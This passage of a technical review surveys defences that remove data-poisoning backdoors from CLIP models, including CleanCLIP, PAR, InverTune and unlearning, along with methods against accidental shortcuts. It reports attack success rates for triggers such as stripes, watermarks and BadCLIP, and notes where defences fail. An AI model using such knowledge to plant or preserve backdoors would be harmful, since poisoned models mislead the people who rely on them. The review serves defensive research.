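
Verma and colleagues conclude that the combined loss implants the trigger more strongly. Another possibility is that a model pretrained on the within-modality losses already has low values for them, so further training on them changes it little. To test whether a new loss would help, Verma and colleagues added a linear classifier to the image encoder and trained both to predict classes that a stronger model had assigned to the images. This resembles the supervised fine-tuning that had worked for Bansal and colleagues, but the backdoor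 survived. One reason may be that Verma and colleagues tested for the backdoor with zero-shot classification, which still uses the text vector for "banana".

One flaw in the comparison is that it used batches of 256 pairs for the image-text loss but 128 for the combined loss. The smaller batches are unlikely to explain the whole difference in results, because Bansal and colleagues also used batches of 128 and could clean their models. The journal version (2025) reaches the same conclusion about CleanCLIP.

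Palepu and Beam's CLIP encoder had also learned to match altered copies of each X-ray, so these results suggest that its shortcut would be hard to remove. The encoder did partly recover, but with a new head, which Verma and colleagues' models did not have.

### Pushing both encoders away from the poisoned state

*Perturb and Recover* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2026) argues that CleanCLIP removes a trigger only when the distorted copies happen to resemble it. Noise is probably among those distortions, which would explain the good results on noise triggers. The paper tests this with more regular triggers, such as stripes, triangles and the word "Watermarked".

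CleanCLIP did much worse on these triggers. When the trigger was faint stripes over the whole image, the attack still succeeded 61.8% of the time after CleanCLIP. Singh and colleagues then added stripes to the distortions, which cut that rate to 0.1% but lowered the rate for the watermark only from 42.4% to 34.6%. Adding stripes to images regardless of their content is a form of cue-balanced training. It worked for the added cue, but a defender rarely knows which cue to add.

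Their own method, PAR, needs no knowledge of the trigger. It keeps CLIP's loss on clean pairs and adds a term that pushes both encoders away from their poisoned state. Let $u_i$ be the current vector of clean image $i$ and $u_i^P$ the vector that the poisoned encoder gave it. The average squared distance is

$$
S_{\text{image}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert u_i-u_i^P\rVert^2
=2-\frac{2}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos(u_i,u_i^P)
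$$

and $S_{\text{text}}$ is the same quantity for captions. PAR minimises

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{PAR}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}}-\tfrac12\Big(\mathbf{1}[S_{\text{image}}\le\kappa]\,S_{\text{image}}+\mathbf{1}[S_{\text{text}}\le\kappa]\,S_{\text{text}}\Big)
$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Each distance grows until it passes the threshold $\kappa$, at which point its term switches off and the ordinary loss restores performance. Singh and colleagues set $\kappa$ to 2.15, which corresponds to an average cosine of −0.075, so a typical vector ends up slightly more than a right angle away from its old direction. Lubana and colleagues' barrier loss also drives a network away from its old solution, but it requires images with the cue.

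Moving the encoders' outputs far from the originals does not guarantee that the backdoor is removed. Suppose we reverse the sign of every number in both encoders' outputs. Each vector now points the opposite way, so both distances equal 4, well above the threshold. But the similarity between any image and any text is unchanged, so the backdoor works exactly as before. Whether PAR removes a trigger therefore depends on which of the many distant solutions training finds, and this can only be determined by experiment.

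Singh and colleagues poisoned OpenAI's pretrained CLIP models by fine-tuning them on about 400,000 image-text pairs, 2,000 of which contained the trigger. They then tried to remove the trigger's effect by fine-tuning the models on 250,000 other pairs. The table gives attack success rates on ImageNet, in percent, for two image encoders, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT-B/32).

| Trigger | ResNet-50, before | CleanCLIP | PAR | ViT-B/32, before | CleanCLIP | PAR |
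|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch of noise | 99.2 | 14.5 | 6.3 | 89.9 | 6.4 | 0.1 |
| Patch of stripes | 99.8 | 62.3 | 42.4 | 99.1 | 86.8 | 50.1 |
| Faint noise | 99.4 | 19.5 | 0.0 | 50.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Faint stripes | 95.6 | 61.8 | 0.1 | 99.8 | 15.2 | 0.1 |
| Triangles | 85.7 | 48.7 | 10.3 | 99.7 | 91.4 | 15.9 |
| Watermark text | 95.6 | 42.4 | 18.1 | 99.8 | 62.9 | 37.3 |
| Patch optimised against CLIP (BadCLIP) | 98.8 | 40.1 | 30.4 | 95.0 | 19.6 | 18.2 |

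PAR beat CleanCLIP on every trigger, but it left several backdoors usable. The striped patch still worked on about half the images with the vision transformer. PAR's effectiveness also depended on the task. For the same model, it reduced the triangle trigger's attack success rate to 15.9% in classification, but in caption retrieval on MS-COCO the trigger still brought up the target 91.5% of the time.

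### Learning rate, accuracy and synthetic images

Part of PAR's advantage comes from its learning-rate schedule, which starts at a higher rate than the one Singh and colleagues used for CleanCLIP. When they ran PAR on the ResNet-50 with CleanCLIP's schedule, the attack success rate was 51.5% for the striped patch and 25.4% for faint stripes, compared with 42.4% and 0.1% under PAR's own schedule. They write that the schedule has little effect, which seems inconsistent with the result for faint stripes. PAR still did better than CleanCLIP when both used the same schedule.

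Raising CleanCLIP's learning rate by 50% also lowered the attack success rate for the striped patch, from 62.3% to 16.8%, but accuracy fell from 53.0% to 49.8%. Singh and colleagues conclude that CleanCLIP removes such triggers by moving the weights away from the poisoned model, not through its within-modality losses. Giving those losses up to 1,000 times their usual weight hardly changed the attack success rate. The learning-rate result agrees with Lubana and colleagues' finding that large learning rates can remove a shortcut but also damage what the network learned earlier.

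PAR lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy by three to five points. An unpoisoned CLIP model lost about as much, falling from 59.6% to 54.3%, so the loss comes from the method and not from removing the trigger. Cleaning a model as a precaution therefore lowers its accuracy even if it had no backdoor. A larger vision transformer, ViT-L/14, lost more accuracy, falling from 73.5% to 65.8% with the striped patch and from 73.7% to 65.2% with the watermark. PAR completely removed the striped-patch backdoor from this model and reduced the watermark's success rate to 17.0%, whereas CleanCLIP left both success rates above 83%.

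The clean pairs can be synthetic. Singh and colleagues also used captioned images from a text-to-image model, which a defender can generate without checking web data for poison. The table shows results for ViT-B/32, in percent.

| Cleaning data for PAR | Striped patch: accuracy | Attack success | Watermark: accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250,000 real pairs | 54.4 | 50.1 | 56.1 | 37.3 |
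| 250,000 synthetic pairs | 50.0 | 15.9 | 49.5 | 5.9 |
| 500,000 synthetic pairs | 48.0 | 3.7 | 49.3 | 5.2 |

The synthetic pairs removed more of each backdoor but lowered ImageNet accuracy by another four to seven points. Some of the extra removal may come from moving the model further, though raising the threshold with real pairs had a smaller effect. At $\kappa=2.3$, accuracy with the striped patch was 52.3% and the attack success rate was 40.6%. The synthetic pairs barely reduced retrieval performance on MS-COCO, possibly because their captions were better.

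PAR also worked when some of the cleaning data was poisoned, though less well. With 50 poisoned images among the 250,000 pairs, it reduced the success rate of the faint-stripe trigger on the ResNet-50 from 95.6% to 10.7%, compared with 0.1% when all the pairs were clean.

### Methods that look for the trigger

PAR changes the whole model because it works without information about the trigger. Other methods first try to identify the trigger. *InverTune* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) starts by computing a single perturbation that makes the model misclassify images in general. A poisoned model tends to misclassify them as the target class, which reveals that class. *InverTune* then searches for a pattern that pushes images towards the target class, identifies the neurons that respond to the pattern, and fine-tunes only those neurons so that they respond the same way with and without it.

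This cleaning method reportedly reduced BadCLIP's success rate from 98.36% to 0.49%, using a tenth of the clean data that earlier methods needed. In a separate experiment with the same type of encoder, the success rate after PAR was 30.4%. The abstract gives 97.87 points as the average fall in success rate across leading attacks, but that is the fall for BadCLIP alone. Across six attacks on ImageNet, the average fall was 89.88 points, and accuracy after cleaning averaged 54.96%.

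*CLIP-Inspector* (2026) covers CLIP models that users have adapted by learning a prompt instead of changing the encoders. It reconstructs a possible trigger for each class, selects the most suspicious one, adds it to clean images and fine-tunes on them with their correct labels. This brought attack success below 10%. With an approximate trigger, the defender can turn cue-free data into cue-balanced data, so training can penalise the shortcut directly. The approach depends on a good reconstruction, so an attacker can try to design a trigger that is hard to reconstruct.

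*Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) also detects the trigger first and uses it to choose the fine-tuning data. On OpenAI's CLIP, it reports an attack success rate of 13.87%, compared with 17% for CleanCLIP, and accuracy 1.2 points higher. The difference is small, and the comparison may not come from a single set of runs, because the CleanCLIP figures are identical to those Bansal and colleagues published.

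Another approach is possible with access to the poisoned training data. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Backdoor Defense in Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, use an unpoisoned CLIP model to flag pairs whose image and caption fit badly. They train the poisoned model further on these pairs to exaggerate its response to the trigger, which makes the truly poisoned pairs easier to identify. They then make the original poisoned model forget those pairs. This is machine unlearning in its usual sense, and it suits a backdoor because, unlike most accidental shortcuts, a backdoor is created by a small set of examples. The search for mismatched captions should also work poorly when the attacker leaves the captions correct. A related detection method that Bansal and colleagues tried found only 3 of 1,500 such images.

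A defender can also leave the poisoned model as it is and clean the images. *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026) describes a method that finds suspicious regions of an image, paints over them and passes the result to CLIP. The method needs no access to the model's weights, but the shortcut remains in the model, so any trigger the method misses will still work.

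## Training methods that do weaken a shortcut

People can often identify or guess the cue behind an accidental shortcut, such as a background, a hospital's mark or a patient's gender, unlike a planted trigger. Methods for weakening accidental shortcuts differ mainly in how much information they require. Some require knowledge of the cue, so that it can be replaced, isolated or described in words. Others require *group labels*, which give each training image's class and whether it has the cue. The least demanding methods use only the class labels or captions already in the data.

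### Replacing the background

If the cue is the background, one can cut out the objects and paste them onto other backgrounds. Roder and Schweighofer (2026) automate this for supervised classifiers in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*. They use a coarse grid to mark the object in a few hundred images, then train a second network to find it in the rest. An image generator fills the hole each object leaves. During training, they paste each object onto a background from a randomly chosen class. This balances the cue across classes while keeping the ordinary classification loss.

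Background swapping works even if every original image has the usual background. Roder and Schweighofer trained ResNet-50 classifiers on Waterbirds without any waterbirds on land or landbirds on water. Worst-group accuracy was 33.4% with ordinary training and 15.1% with last-layer retraining, which needs examples that break the pattern. An earlier method that also edits images, but needs an exact outline of every bird, reached 79.1%. Background swapping reached 92.2% with 287 hand-marked images.

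The same study also included a reversed-cue test on Spawrious, a set of generated pictures of dogs. In training, each pair of breeds had its own two backgrounds, and in the test the pairs exchanged backgrounds. On the hardest version, the swapping method raised worst-group accuracy from 51.3% to only 64.3%. Zero-shot CLIP scored 79.9% there but only 31.5% on Waterbirds, so its robustness to backgrounds varies greatly between datasets.

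Finding the object accurately matters more than filling the background realistically. Filling it with each image's average colour instead of using the generator lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by only about two points, whereas masks that missed the edges of the bird did much more harm. The classifiers started from ImageNet weights and trained only on the recombined images, so these experiments show that swapping can prevent a shortcut, but they don't test whether it removes one that a network has already learned from the same task.

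### Teaching CLIP to ignore backgrounds

In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas apply a similar idea to CLIP's image encoder. They report the first worst-group accuracy above 90% on Waterbirds when every bird in the classifier's training data has its usual background, a mark that Roder and Schweighofer's supervised network also passed. A search in October found no stronger published result from 2026 for a CLIP encoder under that condition.

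The method first gives each object a target vector, or anchor. It pastes the object onto $K$ random backgrounds, encodes the results with a frozen copy of CLIP and averages the vectors:

$$
a=\frac{\bar z}{\lVert\bar z\rVert},\qquad
\bar z=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}f^*(x_k)
$$

where $x_k$ is the object on background $k$ and $f^*$ is the frozen encoder, with each output scaled to length 1. Then it trains the encoder $f$ to give the object nearly the same vector on any new background $\hat x$, by minimising

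$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}=1-\cos\big(f(\hat x),a\big)
$$

The averaging works if an image's vector is roughly the sum of an object part and a background part. The object part is the same in every copy, while the background parts average to the same vector for every class. Zaazou and Thomas tested this assumption on 300,000 composite images by measuring the cosine between each composite's vector and the sum of its two parts' vectors. The average was 0.82 for CLIP and 0.91 for SigLIP 2, a newer vision-language encoder, compared with 0.72 to 0.75 for supervised networks of similar size.

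These scores make the assumption look stronger than it is, because CLIP's image vectors all point in broadly similar directions. If any two images had a cosine of 0.6, even an unrelated image would score $1.2/\sqrt{3.2}=0.67$, so the experiments with trained classifiers are better evidence for the method.

Zaazou and Thomas froze the new encoder and trained a linear head on it. Worst-group accuracy was nearly the same whether 95% or 100% of the birds in the head's training images had their usual background. The original CLIP reached 51.3% by zero-shot classification. A control trained on the same composites with the same computing budget but an ordinary classification loss did worse, so the gain does not come only from seeing more backgrounds.

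The anchors also preserve what CLIP learned in pretraining. When Zaazou and Thomas replaced them with one random direction per class, the encoder still learned to ignore backgrounds, reaching 90.2% on synthetic birds, but its worst-group accuracy fell to 11.7% on real photographs from outside the training data.

The Waterbirds result somewhat overstates how well the method works, because the synthetic training images combine birds and scenes from the same two collections used to build Waterbirds. Zaazou and Thomas also report better performance on real photographs of animals and vehicles, which is a harder test.

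This can work even if the encoder keeps some information about the background. In the two-feature example from the section on heads, a new head trained on perfectly aligned marks gave a score proportional to $x_1+9x_2$, where $x_1$ is the core feature and $x_2$ is the mark. If further training first shrinks the encoder's second output from $3x_2$ to $0.2x_2$, the same head training gives $x_1+0.04x_2$. The head then barely uses the mark, even though the mark predicts every label and a probe could still recover it from the sign of the second output.

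### Using images that contain only the cue

A background with no object in it should not favour any class. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Feature Eraser*, use this to correct CLIP's predictions at test time without changing either encoder. For each test image, a segmentation program separates the object from the background. The method then adjusts the text prompt that precedes the class names until CLIP's prediction for the background alone is close to an even split. The prompt consists of learned vectors instead of actual words, and the loss is

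$$
\mathcal{L}_e=\mathrm{KL}(P_e\,\Vert\,q)=\ln K-H(P_e)
$$

where $P_e$ is the prediction for the background, $q$ gives each of the $K$ classes equal probability and $H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out a prediction is. With two classes, a prediction of 90% to 10% gives a loss of 0.37 and an even split gives zero.

For two classes with text vectors $t_1$ and $t_2$ of length 1, an even split requires the background's vector $z_e$ to satisfy $z_e\cdot(t_1-t_2)=0$. If the whole image's vector is roughly the sum of an object part and a background part, the background contributes nothing to the difference between the class scores. Identical text vectors would also satisfy the equation, but the classifier could not distinguish the classes. Ma and colleagues guard against such solutions with another term that favours confident predictions on the features they want to keep.

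On Waterbirds, this raised CLIP's worst-group accuracy from 40.0% to 65.3% and its average accuracy from 67.7% to 78.2%. Simply masking the background gave a worst-group accuracy of 51.5%. The gain was smaller for BLIP-2, another vision-language model. Its worst-group accuracy rose from 28.2% to 34.7%, while its average accuracy fell by two percentage points.

Ma and colleagues also tried a version that doesn't need the background's outline and instead treats the four corners of the image as the part that should not determine the class. On selected difficult classes from Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, accuracy rose from 23.2% to 42.4%. Both versions leave the shortcut in the model, so its effect returns when someone uses CLIP with an ordinary prompt. The user also has to optimise a prompt for each image.

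A more permanent approach is to train on cue-only images. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) does this for models that answer questions about pictures. Its simplest loss is

$$
\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\log P(y_r\mid x_r)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\log P(y_f\mid x_f)
$$

where $x_r$ shows the object without its background, $x_f$ shows the background without the object, and $y_r$ and $y_f$ are both "yes, the object is there". The weight $\lambda$ is positive, so training raises the probability of "yes" for the object and lowers it for the background. The second term has no lower limit, which can make training unstable, so the paper also tests versions that measure change relative to the original model.

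The paper reports fewer invented objects in most of its tests. Training these question-answering models changed only the layers that connect the image encoder to the language model and a small correction to the language model. The image encoder stayed frozen, so any background information in the image vectors remains.

### Describing the cue in words

Fine-tuning CLIP can strengthen its reliance on backgrounds even when nobody has added a cue. In *StarFT*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a CLIP model on ImageNet with the contrastive loss and tested it on Waterbirds without training on any Waterbirds images. Worst-group accuracy fell from 25.9% to 21.5%.

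StarFT tries to prevent this by comparing the model's response to misleading captions with that of the original CLIP. A language model suggests features that image classifiers often misuse, such as backgrounds, and phrases that describe them. The method adds these phrases to the class captions, producing texts such as "a photo of a camel in the desert". For each image, it takes the modified captions that belong to other classes in the batch and computes how the model divides its probability among them. The loss is

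$$
\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrastive}}+\lambda\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{KL}(\tilde q_i\,\Vert\,q_i)
$$

where $q_i$ is the fine-tuned model's distribution for image $i$, $\tilde q_i$ is the original model's, $N$ is the number of images in the batch, and $\lambda$ starts at 0.5 and declines during training. If fine-tuning makes a photograph of a husky match "in the snow" more strongly, the distribution shifts towards other animals in the snow and the loss rises.

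With this term, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 40.2%, still about 50 points below the average accuracy of 90.1%, so much of the original problem probably remains. ImageNet accuracy was 82.9%, slightly above the 82.6% for contrastive fine-tuning alone.

StarFT also beat the original CLIP, which is odd because the added term only trains the model to keep the original's response to backgrounds. One of Kim and colleagues' comparisons suggests that the choice of phrases matters less than the method's name implies. Average accuracy on four altered versions of ImageNet was 60.6% without the extra term, 63.8% when the captions ended in random words, and 64.2% when they ended in descriptions of likely cues. Staying close to the original model therefore accounts for most of the gain on these datasets. Kim and colleagues' main results do not include the same comparison for Waterbirds.

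### Changing the mix of groups

Anyone with group labels can weaken the link between cue and label in the fine-tuning data. Wang and Russakovsky did this with bags under the eyes in CelebA. They took a ResNet-50 pretrained without labels and fine-tuned every layer on 1,024 faces. Women and men were equally common, but only 20% of the faces with eye bags were women's, in both the fine-tuning and test data. They then raised that share in the fine-tuning data without changing the test data.

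The table gives the AUC and the gap, in percentage points, between the false positive rates for men and women. The last two columns show the results of reweighting existing images in the loss instead of collecting new ones.

| Women's share of faces with eye bags | AUC, new images | Gap, new images | AUC, reweighted | Gap, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | 46 | 0.892 | 45 |
| 30% | 0.88 | 27 | 0.886 | 34 |
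| 40% | 0.85 | 5 | 0.86 | 17 |

Raising the share of women among people with eye bags from 20% to 30% cut the gap almost in half without visibly lowering the AUC. Reweighting reduced the gap less. It can produce the same 30% share by counting each woman with eye bags 1.5 times and each man with them 0.875 times, but it adds no new faces for the network to learn from.

Wang and Russakovsky also trained networks to recognise chairs in 5,000 photographs from MS-COCO, where gender was again the cue. Changing the mix from 20% to 40% reduced the gap from 2.4 to 0.2 points, and the AUC stayed at 0.84. With only 128 faces from CelebA, they needed larger changes to the mix.

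They tried eleven mixes for each task, and the best one varied, so a practitioner would need a validation set with gender labels to choose it. Overcorrecting could teach the network the opposite link. The starting network had also never trained on a task that linked eye bags to gender, so much of the 46-point gap may come from the fine-tuning data rather than an inherited shortcut. If so, the experiment shows more about how to avoid teaching a bias than about how to remove one.

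### Finding the cue automatically

Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues (2024), in *RAVL*, look for cues in a vision-language model after someone has fine-tuned it. Their method cuts labelled validation images into regions and groups regions that look alike to the model. It then searches for groups that contribute to wrong predictions and whose presence changes the model's accuracy. For a group of regions $c$ and a class $y$, the measure of that change is

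$$
G_c^y=w\,(p_{\text{in}}-p_{\text{out}}),\qquad
w=\frac{2\min(n_{\text{in}},n_{\text{out}})}{n_{\text{in}}+n_{\text{out}}}
$$

where $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ are the accuracies on images of class $y$ with and without such a region, and $n_{\text{in}}$ and $n_{\text{out}}$ are the numbers of those images. The weight $w$ is small when nearly all the images fall on one side, so a few unusual photographs cannot dominate the ranking.

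The search identified shop signs as a possible cue in one of OpenAI's CLIP models, which recognised 79.4% of fast-food restaurants in photographs with signs and 31.2% in those without. It also identified metal clips on patients' clothing as a possible cue in PubMedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP. That model recognised 35.3% of enlarged hearts when clips were visible and 20.0% when they weren't. These comparisons are between different images, so they don't prove that the signs or clips cause the predictions.

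Once the method has a suspected cue, it fine-tunes a new model with a loss that treats regions separately. Part of this loss is

$$
\mathcal{L}_A^i=-\log\frac{s_i}{s_i+\sum_{j:\,y_j\neq y_i}s_j+\sum_{r\in R}e^{\langle f(r),g(y_i)\rangle/\tau}}
$$

Here $y_i$ is the class that image $i$'s caption mentions, and $R$ contains the suspected cue regions in the batch. The term $s_j$ is $\exp(m_j/\tau)$, where $m_j$ is the highest similarity between that class's text and any ordinary region of image $j$, and $\tau$ is the temperature. The final sum increases the loss when a cue region matches the class text. For example, if flowers are the cue for butterflies, the model has to match "butterfly" to the insect more strongly than to the flower. A second term compares each image's regions with the texts of different classes, and the method also keeps CLIP's ordinary loss.

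Varma and colleagues tested RaVL on models they had deliberately given shortcuts. In the 106 cases with real photographs where the search had found the cue most reliably, worst-group accuracy averaged 31.0% with ordinary fine-tuning, 37.7% when the model was shown more of the underrepresented examples, and 40.8% with RaVL. The paper's headline improvement of 8.2% is relative to the 37.7% result, a gain of about three percentage points.

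Overall accuracy was 70.2%, almost 30 points higher than accuracy on the worst group. Much of the shortcut may therefore remain, although some groups may also be harder for other reasons. In these controlled tests, the method received the objects' true bounding boxes, which ordinary users would have to obtain or approximate.

The method in *Calibrating Multi-modal Representations* (You, Min and colleagues, 2024) trains CLIP's last projection layer in the ordinary way and, without looking for the cue, collects the training images that the model still gets wrong. If the model relies on backgrounds, these will often be images whose background disagrees with the class. Only 240 of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds have such a mismatch, and the model's errors are an easy way to look for them.

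The method then retrains the projection layer to move each of these images towards others of its class. For an image with output vector $u$, the loss is

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{cal}}=-\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\log\frac{e^{u\cdot p/\tau}}{e^{u\cdot p/\tau}+\sum_{n\in N}e^{u\cdot n/\tau}}
$$

where $P$ contains vectors of correctly classified images from the same class and a running estimate of the class average, $N$ contains vectors from other classes, and $\tau$ is a temperature. A further term applies a similar pull and push to the whole training set, which keeps the layer from fitting only the difficult images.

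The table shows worst-group and average accuracy in percent on Waterbirds and on the chest X-rays of CheXpert.

| Encoder and training | Waterbirds, worst | Waterbirds, average | CheXpert, worst | CheXpert, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 45.6 | 94.1 | 18.5 | 90.0 |
| ResNet-50, calibrated | 76.9 | 77.6 | 54.4 | 62.8 |
| Vision transformer, ordinary | 57.9 | 97.6 | 14.1 | 90.5 |
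| Vision transformer, calibrated | 88.2 | 96.8 | 64.1 | 73.5 |

On Waterbirds, the method raised the vision transformer's worst-group accuracy by 30 points and lowered its average accuracy by less than one point, which is impressive for a method that uses no group labels. On chest X-rays, average accuracy fell by 17 points for the vision transformer and 27 for the ResNet-50. All layers before the projection layer stayed frozen, so any information they encode about the cue is still available to another head. The method also needs some training images that break the pattern linking the cue to the label.

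### Checking whether the shortcut is gone

Most of these papers judge success by worst-group accuracy, although Wang and Lu's results for last-layer retraining showed that it can rise while much of the cue's influence remains. In the normal model from the chest X-ray section, it can rise even if the response to the cue does not change. Suppose the evidence from the bird has strength $c$ and the background adds or subtracts $s$. Accuracy for waterbirds is then $\Phi(c+s)$ on water and $\Phi(c-s)$ on land. With $c=1$ and $s=1$, these are 97.7% and 50%. If training raises $c$ to 2 and leaves $s$ at 1, they become 99.9% and 84.1%. Worst-group accuracy has risen by 34 points, but the background still shifts the score by the same amount.

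Changing the classification threshold can have a similar effect. If waterbirds on land are the worst group, lowering the threshold for predicting "waterbird" improves accuracy on them but reduces it on landbirds.

Comparisons between papers are even less reliable. Kim and colleagues reported a worst-group accuracy of 25.9% for zero-shot CLIP on Waterbirds before any correction, while Zaazou and Thomas reported 51.3%, although both used ViT-B/16 models trained on LAION, a public collection of web images. Choices such as prompt wording can therefore affect accuracy as much as some of the remedies do.

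Palepu and Beam's three tests, with the cue absent, aligned and reversed, are a better check. After a successful correction, the three scores should agree and be as high as those of a network that never learned the shortcut. The tests should also cover different forms of the cue, because a model that has learned to ignore sticky notes may still respond to watermarks. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* uses an image editor to add seven kinds of writing to photographs, including neon signs, billboards and watermarks, because earlier test sets covered too few.

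A linear probe for the cue can add to these tests but not replace them, as Stojnić and colleagues' results for camera traces showed. Its accuracy should be compared with that of a probe on an ordinary encoder, since features from any good encoder can be used to distinguish water from land. If the probe still detects the cue, a new head could learn to use it again.

The most demanding check of whether a shortcut is gone is to continue training the corrected model on data where the cue again agrees with the label, measuring reversed-cue accuracy at short intervals. A control that never had the shortcut should get the same training, since any network may eventually learn a useful cue. If the corrected model comes to rely on the cue much sooner than the control, the earlier training had only hidden the shortcut.

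The table lists the checks in each paper's main experiments.

| Paper | Dependence on the cue | Evidence from inside the encoder | Cue made predictive again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roder and Schweighofer | Worst group, and a reversed-cue test on dogs | None | No |
| *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* | Worst group, with balanced test groups | Anchors compared with texts for objects and backgrounds | Partly, with a new head on a frozen encoder |
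| Ma and colleagues | Worst group | Heatmaps of the original CLIP | No |
| Kim and colleagues | Worst group | Heatmaps | No |
| Wang and Russakovsky | Gap in false positives between men and women | None | No |
| Varma and colleagues | Worst group, for whole images and regions | Classification of separate regions | No |
| You and colleagues | Worst group | Two-dimensional plots of the vectors | No |

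None of these papers relies on a probe for the cue to support its claims. The plots in You et al. show the classes separating more clearly after calibration, but reducing hundreds of dimensions to two can hide a direction that still encodes the background. Palepu and Beam's experiment showed that heatmaps are also weak evidence.

Zaazou and Thomas come closest to testing whether reliance on the cue returns. They trained a head on images of birds whose backgrounds predicted every label, and it still did well when the backgrounds were reversed. But the encoder was frozen, so it could not relearn the cue. If a hospital fine-tuned all of an encoder's weights on its own marked X-rays, the encoder could relearn the cue.
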